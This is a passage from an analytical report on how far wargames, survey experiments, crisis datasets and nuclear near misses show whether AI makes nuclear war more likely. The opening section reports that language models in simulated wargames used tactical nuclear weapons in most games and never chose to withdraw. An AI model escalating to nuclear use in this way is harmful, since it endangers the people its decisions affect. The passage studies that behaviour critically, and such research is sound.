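The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, which corresponds to 20 of the 21, according to a figure League and Dawson quote from Payne. No model ever chose to give way or withdraw. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and won 75 per cent of those with one. The deadlines limited how long a game lasted, as the last round does in SIGNAL, and not how long a model had to think, so they are not evidence about decision time.

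League and Dawson expected the same result but didn't get it. In their game, Red and Blue had nuclear weapons and a long-standing border dispute. The models avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The models used nuclear weapons only when Red was given the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

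League and Dawson suspect that the goals of the game cause the escalation, whereas Panda and Reddie, like Johnson, blame the texts that models learn from. League and Dawson acknowledge that their runs can't settle this. They played each version only a few times, and their models wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu. A few hundred games with one model, varying the goals and the menu separately, would probably show whether the goals or the menu matters more.

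Such an experiment would still measure only that model. Copies of one model share the same biases, so a thousand games measure its habits very precisely but don't show whether people share them. These habits can be quite specific. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, the model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, regardless of earlier events in the game. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, seven of the eight models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use most often when advising North Korea.

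*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, accepts that abstract games between models offer limited insight into real escalation. It proposes more concrete scenarios, and a model that works from military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human exercises. Even with this material, the results would still come from a model, though they may suggest possibilities that a planner had missed.

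To test whether language models can stand in for human players, Lamparth and colleagues had three older OpenAI models simulate teams in the Taiwan game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the teams of human experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. All three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also let the AI weapon pick targets more often, differences that a single score for aggressiveness would hide.

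The models were worst at representing disagreement. When they wrote out a team's discussion, the simulated players showed what Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change what the team did.

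## Survey experiments on automated nuclear threats and trust in machines

Like an experimental wargame, a survey experiment assigns participants to groups at random. But each participant reads a short text and answers questions about it alone, without teammates or an opponent. The researchers vary a few sentences of the text between groups, so if the groups' answers differ by an amount too large to be chance, those sentences must have caused the difference.

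In return, the samples can be large, and 800 respondents count as 800 observations because each person answers separately. Researchers also often preregister their hypotheses, which means filing them before collecting data, so readers can see which predictions failed.

### A Russian threat with and without a computer

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, used this design to ask whether a government could gain from deliberately automating its nuclear launch. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out could be suicidal. Giving the decision to a computer that would launch anyway could make the threat more believable, much as a driver in a game of chicken shows he can't swerve by throwing out the steering wheel.

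Automated nuclear threats have a precedent in Perimeter, or Dead Hand, a semi-automatic system that the Soviet Union built. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it had lost contact with the leadership, the system would pass launch authority to an officer in a bunker.

In the experiment's scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Respondents first read a vague warning from President Putin not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there, then an explicit threat to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO did so. In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, Russia's AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft.

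Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times. In September 2023 they surveyed 800 members of the British public. In February 2024 they surveyed about 1,060 people and removed the sentences saying whether Putin or a computer had the final say, since a real system might include an override. In October 2024 they surveyed 117 British members of parliament (MPs). Because this sample was so small, they showed each MP both threats, in random order.

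| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 800 | Public, about 1,060 | MPs, 117 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | up 12.3 points | up | up 0.6 points, not significant |
| Support for crossing the line | down | down, not significant | down about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | up over 13 points | up | up 1.6 points, not significant |

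In the first sample, 20 per cent of participants strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when Putin kept control. Support for crossing it still ranged from 42 to 47 per cent across the groups. Contrary to three preregistered predictions, automation did not significantly change how threatening Russia seemed, support for military spending, or support for nuclear disarmament.

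The politicians saw much less difference between the two threats. On average they put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5 per cent if Putin decided and 39.1 per cent if a computer did. For an accident, the figures were 26.3 and 28.2 per cent. Yet automation made them less willing to cross the line, by nine points, or a net change of about ten MPs.

These results fit poorly with the theory that automation makes a threat more believable and so makes people more willing to back down. Only the first sample clearly shows both steps. The second found the automated threat more believable but was not significantly more willing to back down, and the MPs were more willing to back down without finding it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Both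 explanations are reasonable, but they were proposed after the results were known and nobody has tested them.

A leader may also get much of the benefit by making an explicit threat without automating it. In Schwartz and Horowitz's 2025 preprint, 35 per cent of the first public sample thought nuclear use more likely than not after the vague warning, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat of either kind.

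### A threat that everyone knows is real

The experiment measures what people believe about an automated threat, and it removes the doubt a real government would have. Both versions state that British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed Putin's order. The automated version adds that the agencies have confirmed the launch system is on.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, accept that such a system would be extremely hard to verify and that states would have a reason to bluff about having one. They call their effects "meaningful but modest". If a government thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the system existed, and otherwise treated the announcement as an ordinary threat, the 12.3-point effect would shrink to about 3.7 points. They say their results suggest that a reasonable chance of the system being real might be enough to make a target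 consider backing down. That may be true, but they never varied respondents' certainty that the system was real, so the experiment provides no direct evidence for it.

The results also cannot show that AI matters more than other ways of giving up control, because no respondent read about a simple rule-based computer or a general with advance permission to fire. Either might have been just as frightening.

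Even a large effect would not show that automation makes nuclear war more likely. If NATO backs down, that crisis may end without nuclear use. The danger is that if the threat worked, governments would be tempted to automate and invade, and one day the system would malfunction or the target would refuse to give way. Testing whether they would be tempted would require asking people who play the threatening side. Some teams in the International Crisis Wargame did plan to automate their launch, but their aim was to make sure they could retaliate.

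### Who follows a machine's bad advice?

The experiments on automation bias come closer to measuring behaviour, because respondents do a task with right and wrong answers. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Each person had to use features such as tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's.

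Respondents completed five practice rounds and then ten real ones, in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and respondents could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing and training or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

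They expected people who know a little about AI to trust it most. They combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. People at the bottom of the index changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent in the middle and 16 per cent at the top. The drop at the top is less certain than the rise before it, because three quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs to 1, and only 25 people in the sample answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

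Changing an answer also doesn't necessarily mean trusting a machine too much, because the advice was sometimes right. People changed their answers most often for a human when the adviser was well tested, but more often for an AI when the adviser was still being tested.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They estimate that in the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 8 per cent of the time and the civilians 18 per cent. The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was.

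Military training may explain this, but the cadets were not randomly assigned to it, and they made only 20 such errors in total. They were also better at the task in practice, getting 77 per cent correct against the civilians' 52 per cent, although the gap between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. The cadets also answered in 2025, three years after the civilians, when people had seen much more of what AI gets wrong.

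Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that distrust of algorithms is more common than automation bias. This conclusion seems unsupported, because the analysis apparently counts respondents as rejecting the AI's advice even when they were right, the AI agreed and they kept the same answer. The 702 civilians had five easier rounds each, with an AI adviser in about 45 per cent of them, or about 1,580 rounds. The analysis includes 1,592 rounds, so it must cover nearly all of those with an adviser, including those in which the AI agreed with the respondent's first answer.

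### An experiment modelled on Petrov

A small experiment for an undergraduate thesis more closely resembled nuclear warning. It put 113 people, most with no relevant expertise, in a position like that of the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov in 1983. They faced five crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had 25 warning indicators and 1 minute 45 seconds to decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had attacked.

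In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly harmless, but a supposed AI assessment, written by the student, put the chance of attack at 67 per cent and recommended striking first.

| What participants had | Launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| An AI that had been reliable so far | 31.4% |
| An AI that had made one obvious mistake | 9.1% |

These percentages fit 3 of 34 people, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44. If the reliable AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap this large between the first two groups about 3 per cent of the time. The result is interesting but fragile, since it would have been unremarkable if a few people had decided differently.

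The experiment had no group with a human adviser, so participants may have been deferring to any confident source with a good record. Some deference was sensible, because the AI had been right four times and might have noticed a pattern they had missed. The most useful finding may be that one visible mistake seemed to remove the effect, which suggests that showing operators a mistake could be a simple way to train them. A real operator might see a system work for years before its first serious error.

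### Whether the public can stand in for leaders

Most of these respondents will never advise a president. One defence of using them is that experimental treatments often affect leaders and the public in similar ways. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental effects across the two groups. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, more than 98 per cent of the pairs did not differ in direction, and almost 90 per cent did not differ in size. But samples of leaders are usually small, which makes real differences hard to detect.

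Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, in *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes*, found substantial gaps between elites and the public. Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, argues that these arise partly because the public knows little about nuclear weapons and rarely thinks about them. A survey of the public is therefore a poor guide to how many leaders would support a strike. It could still show how an automated threat changes leaders' opinions if the change is similar in both groups. But it may not be, since automation raised the MPs' estimate of the chance of nuclear use by less than a point.

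The assumption also looks doubtful for junior staff. Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect the public to differ from the military personnel who identify aircraft, but the later study of cadets found that future officers made the crucial error less than half as often as the public.

Another defence is that leaders listen to the public. In *Atomic Responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) tested this on British parliamentarians and on US and British government employees in policy roles. They varied the level of public support for a nuclear strike that participants read about. Reading that support was high made participants more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none. It also made other countries' nuclear threats seem more credible, but had less effect on participants' views about nuclear retaliation.

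So the public's answers may matter in a crisis like the one over Estonia, which could last for weeks. They matter much less after a missile warning, because a leader with ten minutes to decide has no time to look at polls. And even if public opinion influences leaders, that doesn't make the public's answers a good guide to how leaders themselves would respond.

### Which routes to war a survey can test

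Survey experiments are best suited to testing a single step in one person's thinking. Automation bias is the clearest case, because researchers can deliberately make the machine wrong and count how many people follow it. They could similarly test fears about second-strike capability by telling half the respondents that a rival can track their country's submarines, then asking all of them what they would do.

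Decision time should be easy to vary in a survey by setting a time limit. The aircraft experiments had time limits, but their rounds also differed in how much of the aircraft was hidden, and the harder rounds always came last. The extra switching in those rounds, about 3.5 percentage points with an AI adviser, therefore can't be attributed to time pressure alone.

Survey experiments study people's individual responses, so they can't show two governments provoking each other or autonomous weapons reacting to one another's moves. They can study one government blaming the wrong attacker, but not the war that might follow.

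A survey of people answering alone also reveals little about how an organisation handles one person's mistake. Suppose three officers must each accept a warning before it reaches the president, and each has an 18 per cent chance of accepting a false one, the rate for civilians in the aircraft task. If they judge independently, a false warning reaches the president 0.6 per cent of the time (0.18³). If the second and third officers trust the first, it reaches the president 18 per cent of the time. The danger therefore depends heavily on how the officers influence one another, which such a survey can't measure.

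## Using past crises as evidence about shortened decision time

Survey respondents and wargame players know that nobody will die, so writers on AI often turn to past crises, in which leaders had no such assurance. They argue that having little time to decide made those crises more dangerous, and that AI will make nuclear crises more dangerous by leaving leaders even less time. The argument also assumes that the danger keeps growing as the time shrinks from days to minutes.

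### What the crisis data record

The largest collection of cases comes from the International Crisis Behavior Project, which began cataloguing crises between states in 1975. Its *Version 16* covers 512 crises from 1918 to 2021 and 1,131 "crisis actors", the states that experienced them. A state counts as a crisis actor if its top leaders perceive a threat to basic values, a finite time to respond, and a high probability of military hostilities.

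*International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, 2003) describes how researchers coded an earlier version of the dataset. The coders used diaries, memoirs and speeches to find the day leaders perceived the crisis, then counted the days until the state's main response, counting that first day as day 1. They rated violence on a four-point scale: none, minor clashes, serious clashes or full-scale war.

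The day count measures how long leaders took, whereas the argument is about how long they thought they had. A president who responded in ten minutes because missiles were on the way and one who responded after ten hours because the answer was obvious would both get a day count of 1. The project also has a stress index, but Brecher and Wilkenfeld build it from the type of threat and the adversaries' difference in power, without using time.

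A "finite" time can also last months. In 1950 Bulgaria decreed that all Turks in the country must leave within three months, and *Near crises in world politics* (Iakhnis and James, 2019) treats this as substantial time pressure on Turkey.

The data therefore can't show how much decision time affects violence, and studies that use them have tended to test other causes. Murauskaite (2024) examined 360 cases for the effects of relative power, regime type, state capacity and the use of proxies. Trumbore and Boyer (2000), in *International Crisis Decisionmaking as a Two-Level Process*, analysed 895 cases and found that the most common influence was action and reaction between the states. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2025) likewise argue that whether a state responds with violence should depend on whether its adversary's previous move was violent. If so, a government that fights after a hurried decision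 may be responding to an attack, and might have fought even with a week to decide.

### Why hurried crises would look more violent anyway

If someone did code how much time leaders thought they had in each crisis, the hurried crises would probably be more violent even if haste had no effect, because grave threats cause both haste and violence. The table illustrates this with 200 invented crises in which haste has no effect on violence.

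| | Hurried crises that turned violent | Unhurried crises that turned violent |
|---|---|---|
| Grave threat | 40 of 80 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Mild threat | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All crises | 42 of 100 (42%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

The bottom row alone makes haste appear to more than double the risk. Researchers could adjust for the severity of the threat, because the project records what was under threat, from economic interests to a state's existence. But the categories are broad, and the worst threats within each are probably also the most urgent.

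A bigger problem is that the project's definition excludes crises in which leaders felt no time limit, so the hurried cases have no comparison group. Iakhnis and James have added 86 "near crises", in which leaders did not yet think hostilities were likely. These help researchers study how crises begin, but they also require a perceived time limit. The missing group would be closer to what researchers quoted by SpaceWar call "high-risk episodes", in which leaders see a threat and a heightened chance of fighting but no time limit.

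Few of the crises were between nuclear-armed states, and none of those ended in nuclear use. If there were 20 such crises (an illustrative number), that record would be compatible with a risk of nuclear use of up to 14 per cent in each. Researchers therefore have to study non-nuclear violence and assume that nuclear use has similar causes.

Counting in days can also hide the order of events. Klinenberg, Berman and Klor (2026), in *Timing is Everything*, show that grouping fast exchanges into fixed periods can shrink an estimated effect, exaggerate it or reverse its sign. For example, if one side fires at 9:00, the other retaliates at 9:20 and both stop by noon, daily data show a day of mutual violence followed by a quiet day. The retaliation may seem to have brought peace. A conflict between machines could include hundreds of such exchanges in a single day, which daily data would combine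 into one row.

*Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises* calls for scholars to code how governments make decisions across many cases and add the results to the crisis data. Until they do, evidence on decision time has to come mainly from detailed studies of a few crises.

### July 1914

The political scientist Ole Holsti compared the weeks before the First World War with the Cuban missile crisis, using documents that the leaders wrote or read at the time. *Time Pressure and War Initiation* (Paul, 1995) summarises his work as showing that time pressure became more prominent in decisions as each crisis intensified, and that leaders under stress thought more about the immediate future than the distant one. Holsti called time pressure probably the "most pernicious attribute of a crisis". In 1914, leaders also tended to think that they had few options while their enemies were free to choose.

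Holsti's evidence is good for showing how leaders experience a crisis but weaker for showing whether haste causes war. Leaders felt pressed for time in both crises, but only one ended in war. We would also expect documents to mention time more often as war approaches if the approach of war caused the hurry.

Some of the haste in 1914 was deliberate. Austria-Hungary took 25 days after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand to send Serbia an ultimatum, then gave it 48 hours to reply. Serbia met the deadline and accepted most of the demands, but Austria-Hungary broke off relations. Another week would probably not have changed this, because Austria-Hungary's government had already decided on war. The argument that short decision time contributes to escalation fits the next few days better, when Russian and German generals warned that waiting would let the other side mobilise first. Even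 then, the pressure came from war plans and beliefs about the enemy as well as from how fast railways could move troops.

Paul distinguishes the immediate pressure at the height of a crisis from a slower kind, which can last two or three years, in which leaders believe it is "now or never" because their military advantage will fade. Before the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush rejected a strategy of containing Iraq, reportedly saying there was not "time politically" for it. A government that expected a rival's AI to expose its submarines in two years might feel the same pressure, and AI would then add to the danger without shortening anyone's warning time.

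### Hurried choices in experiments

Experiments can separate haste from the threat that usually comes with it. In *Shooting From the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer (2025) asked 1,253 American adults to imagine leading the United States while a hostile country massed troops on a smaller neighbour's border. Participants could continue diplomacy or order air strikes. Half were told they had to respond quickly and saw a 15-second countdown. The others had to think about the advantages and disadvantages for at least 30 seconds.

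The hurried group chose air strikes 28 per cent of the time and the slowed group 21 per cent, so the odds of choosing them were about 1.48 times as high in the hurried group. Given the sample sizes, the true difference could plausibly be from about 2 to 12 percentage points. No group answered at its own pace, so the difference may have arisen because haste made people more aggressive or because the instruction to weigh the options made them less so. Telling people that a rapid response is necessary also suggests that the situation is urgent.

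The imaginary opponent had no nuclear weapons and was half as strong as the American forces in the region, so participants had little reason to hold back for fear of retaliation. Rathbun and colleagues used the countdown to bring out gut reactions, and say they do not claim that real decisions are necessarily quick. They also found that words for intuition were more closely associated with words for deterrence in 300 volumes of American diplomatic documents from the Cold War, which is evidence about officials but does not show how deadlines affected them.

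Other laboratory work weakens the case that haste always leads to aggression. In a 1981 experiment, Hasida Ben Zur and Shlomo Breznitz found that people choosing between gambles took fewer risks under severe time pressure and paid more attention to what they might lose. Peter Carnevale and Edward Lawler found in 1986 that time pressure damaged negotiations when the negotiators cared only about their own results, but not when they were trying to cooperate. Rathbun and colleagues borrowed their method from economic games in which hurried players had seemed more generous, but that effect almost disappeared when 21 laboratories repeated one of the experiments.

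People in a hurry generally consider less information and rely more on their first inclination, so whether haste makes them more dangerous depends on what that inclination is.

### Four days in October 1962

President Kennedy's first inclination in the Cuban missile crisis was to attack. An American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 14 October 1962, and Kennedy learned of them on the morning of 16 October. In a meeting he secretly recorded that day, he said the United States was certainly going to "take out these missiles". Much of the discussion was about how large the air attack should be.

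Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, raised the idea of a blockade that evening. Support for it grew over the following days, partly because the air force could not promise to destroy every missile and partly because some advisers thought a surprise attack would be wrong. Kennedy chose the blockade on 20 October and announced it two days later. In a television interview that December, he said that if he had had to act in the first 24 hours, he probably would have chosen less prudently.

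The Cuban missile crisis is the best historical evidence that a shorter deadline can make a leader more aggressive, because there is a record of the same president considering the same problem on different days. It is not conclusive, because McNamara had suggested the blockade within the first day, and Kennedy might have chosen it then if he had been about to give a real order to attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also had the same four days as Kennedy and still wanted to bomb Cuba.

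An air strike would also not necessarily have led to nuclear war. Suppose, using invented figures, that a one-day deadline would have raised the chance of a strike from 10 to 60 per cent, and that the chance of nuclear use was 20 per cent after a strike and 5 per cent after a blockade. The shorter deadline would then have raised the chance of nuclear use from 6.5 to 14 per cent. The recordings help us judge how much more likely a strike would have been, but not how Moscow would have responded. There is reason to fear a nuclear response, since the Soviet forces in Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons that Kennedy didn't know about.

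Having more time to decide is different from being in a longer crisis, which gives accidents more time to happen. On 27 October 1962, Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane over Cuba, and a Soviet submarine may have come close to using a nuclear torpedo. Kennedy benefited most from the days before he announced the blockade, when he could change his mind and the two sides' forces were not yet confronting each other at sea.

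The deadline turned out to be flexible. Kennedy's advisers worried that they had to act before the missiles were ready to fire, but by 28 October American intelligence believed all the medium-range launchers were operational, and Kennedy still had not attacked.

This evidence is hard to extend to a missile warning. Four days is 576 times as long as ten minutes, and the available choices are different. Kennedy could not have organised an air strike on Cuba in ten minutes, so a deadline that short would probably have led him to do nothing at first. Short deadlines favour options that are already prepared. After a missile warning, a retaliation plan is ready, but a leader with a secure second-strike force can also wait. We can't infer from the missile crisis which a president would choose.

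### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

Writers on AI often use the "flash crash" of 2010 as an analogy for events that take seconds, and some warn of a "flash war". At 2:32 p.m. in New York on the day of the crash, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the US market regulators' report, the program based its rate of selling on recent trading volume, without regard to price or time. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and then began trading them rapidly with each other. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster.

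The futures price fell more than 5 per cent in under five minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then recovered. Some individual shares went on trading at prices as low as one cent and as high as $100,000, but most were back near their earlier prices by about three o'clock. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

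In this real crash, as in the invented example of the ship and drone, defensible rules combined to produce a result nobody wanted. However, people chose the crash as an example because it went wrong, so it cannot show how often such interactions happen.

The most important difference is that an exchange can halt everyone's trades at once, because they all pass through its computers and the traders have agreed to its rules. No one has that power over two hostile armed forces. Either could pause its own weapons, but it would have to trust the other not to take advantage. Nor can anyone undo a missile strike afterwards, the way the exchanges cancelled bad trades.

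Even in markets, halts need careful design. After 2010, US regulators introduced pauses for individual shares, and nearly 1,300 occurred on 24 August 2015. Some traders complained that the pauses made it harder to value related investments. A military pause could cause similar confusion if it stopped a state's missile defences but not incoming missiles.

### When faster machines give leaders more time

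The Cuban missile crisis is a good counterexample to the argument's other premise, that AI shortens decision time. Nearly two days passed between the spy plane's flight and Kennedy's briefing, much of it spent transporting, developing and studying the film. If software had recognised the missiles within an hour of the flight, Kennedy would have had almost two more days before they were ready to fire. Slow communication was dangerous too. Messages between Moscow and Washington took hours, and Khrushchev had his final offer read out on the radio partly to save time. The two governments set up a hotline the next year.

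But Kennedy also had time because he could keep the discovery secret for six days. Today, journalists using software to search commercial satellite images might learn of similar missile sites at the same time as the president, and public pressure to respond could begin immediately.

The political scientist John Oneal, whom Paul quotes, judged time pressure by comparing the time available with the time needed to act. By that measure, if AI halves both, leaders are under no more time pressure than before.

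History gives moderate support to the claim that a leader with one day to decide is more likely to use force than the same leader with four, at least when the first plan considered is an attack. It gives much less support to claims about decisions made in minutes, because there are too few known cases. It also can't establish whether AI will give leaders more time or less. Someone who cites 1914 or the Cuban missile crisis as evidence about AI should therefore say which system changes the time available, by how much, and what the leader would do by default when time ran out.

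## Using nuclear near misses as evidence about AI

Crises that last for days provide little evidence about decisions that leaders must make in minutes, so many writers on AI turn to near misses. Some of these began when a warning system reported an attack that wasn't happening, which is the failure people fear from AI in early warning. Four episodes come up most often.

### The submarine, the false alarms and the research rocket

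On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. According to *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the London institute Chatham House, Washington had told Moscow about the charges, but Moscow hadn't told the submarine's crew. B-59 carried nuclear weapons and had lost contact with its superiors. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and reportedly said, "We're going to blast them now!" Another senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded him to wait, and the submarine surfaced.

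The depth charges are well documented, but the outburst comes from the recollections of one man on board, published forty years later. The submariners' accounts of their orders also differ. According to Lewis and colleagues, three officers on B-59 had to agree before it could fire, so any one of them could prevent it. On the other three submarines in the group, the captain and the political officer could have made the decision without a third officer. One of those captains ordered his crew to ready the torpedoes, but mainly because he feared his political officer would report him for hesitating.

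The American alarms came from NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack sent its data to the live warning screens. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes a fault that NORAD could not reproduce. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to a later posting by the Archive. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Officers checked the warning radars, which had detected no missiles.

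On 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing zeros with 2s in messages from NORAD to other command posts, so the messages reported missiles that didn't exist. Bomber crews started their engines, and a command aircraft took off in the Pacific. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, found that officers recognised the mistake within minutes because the sensors showed no launches, the numbers followed no pattern, and different command posts saw different attacks.

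Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was "in no way" close to starting a nuclear war. But in 1985 a witness from the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, testified that the false warnings had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both may be right, because a bomber can take off too early without starting a war.

Sources disagree about the date of even a famous episode from these alarms. A military aide phoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, waking him with a warning that 2,200 missiles were coming. The aide called again to cancel the warning a minute before Brzezinski meant to ring the president. The National Security Archive dated the episode to November 1979 in its 2012 posting, while Kimball (2019) and Lewis and colleagues date it to June 1980.

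Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false, partly because he expected a real first strike to be much larger. Sunlight had probably triggered it. The main dispute is about what would have happened if Petrov had believed the warning. Schwartz and Horowitz write that he decided not to pass the warning on, and that Soviet leaders might have retaliated immediately if he had.

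Pavel Podvig (2022), who runs the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, gives reasons to doubt both points. The computer sent such alarms up the chain of command automatically, and at least three more command centres would have assessed this one. Soviet plans also called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. Podvig argues that the General Staff would at most have issued a preliminary command that prepared the forces to retaliate. His account of the plans is convincing, but leaders can depart from plans, and the Americans might have noticed the preparations and misread them.

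On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews saw a rocket rise from the Norwegian coast. It carried instruments to study the northern lights, but it resembled a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the crews. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Analysts disagree about how seriously anyone considered firing. Russia had reasons not to fire, since there was only one rocket, it was soon clearly heading away from Russia, and relations with Washington were fairly good. Russia's submarines could also have retaliated later if the attack had been real.

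### Luck or working safeguards

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested two theories of accidents against the history of American nuclear weapons. According to the first, well-run organisations can prevent disasters with training and backup systems. According to the second, accidents are normal in complicated systems whose parts affect one another quickly, and backups add further complications. Sagan thought the second theory fitted the history better.

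The alarms of 1979 and 1980 support Sagan, because all three began with a test or a safety check. A simulation caused the first. The second came from a faulty chip in equipment that constantly sent filler messages to show that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The third came on 6 June 1980, when NORAD ran the system again to find the fault, and bomber crews started their engines a second time. Sagan also argued that such alarms could have been much more dangerous during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test.

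Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. He concluded that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge were careful, and that the incidents ranged from not so close to nuclear use to very distant from it. On this reading, a false alarm that officers dismiss in minutes shows that the safeguards work.

The two sides disagree more about what would have happened next than about the events themselves. In a typical near miss, some safeguards fail and at least one holds, so the danger depends on how many others remained and whether the same mistake could have defeated them all. The three command centres above Petrov in the chain of command would have added little protection if they all relied on the same satellite, and much more if they waited for radar confirmation.

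One case described by Lewis and colleagues seems to count against their view that individuals averted disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying instructions. In 1962 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for Britain and the United States, had a code for warning of an imminent Soviet attack: two phone calls, each with three short breaths. The calls came after his arrest. The British officer who received the signal guessed that the Soviets had caught Penkovsky, and disobeyed his instructions by not reporting it. A CIA officer also received the signal and reported it as instructed, but his superiors made further checks and the report did not lead to war.

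### What counts as a near miss

Lewis and colleagues list 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002. They wanted cases in which misjudgement or misperception nearly led to nuclear use, so they left out accidents with weapons and the Berlin crisis of 1961, which they attributed to deliberate manoeuvring. Yet they included a case from 1973 in which nobody misperceived anything. At a meeting during that year's Arab–Israeli war, Israel's defence minister proposed preparing a nuclear demonstration, and the prime minister refused. Two of them, Lewis and Aghlani (2016), later counted 12 incidents in *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons*.

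The US totals in Hart and Goldwater, which cover January 1979 to June 1980, show how much the number of near misses depends on the threshold for counting one. When NORAD's sensors detected something unusual, officers at four command posts held a conference call and could bring in more senior people if the threat seemed real.

| What has to happen for an event to count | Events in 18 months |
|---|---|
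| Officers confer about any warning data | 3,850 |
| They evaluate a possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Senior commanders join a threat assessment | 4 |
| The president joins a missile attack conference | 0 |

Writers can use the record of nuclear near misses to alarm people, by citing the 147 possible attacks that the United States investigated in a year and a half, or to reassure them, by pointing out that nobody ever had to bring the president into a call.

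Even the four threat assessments differ greatly. In March 1980, the projected path of a Soviet test missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, and the call ended five minutes later, according to a White House record published by the National Security Archive. In June 1980, the command posts already believed the data were wrong when the duty officer convened the conference, partly to make sure that everyone knew this.

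In October 1979, a radar in Oregon mistook a falling piece of a rocket for a missile launch. Hart and Goldwater cover this in one sentence. It was probably the false alarm described in the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, in which Brzezinski's aide William Odom wondered how to use the four or five minutes before the expected strike. The alarm isn't among the 13 incidents, although the man who took the call might have included it.

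### None of thirteen

If the 13 incidents were independent and equally dangerous, the formula used earlier for wargames without a nuclear attack gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/13), or about 21 per cent, on the chance of war per incident. If some were more dangerous than others, 21 per cent is the limit on their average, and a single incident, such as the B-59 episode, could have had a much higher chance of leading to war. The incidents weren't fully independent, since three happened during the Cuban missile crisis.

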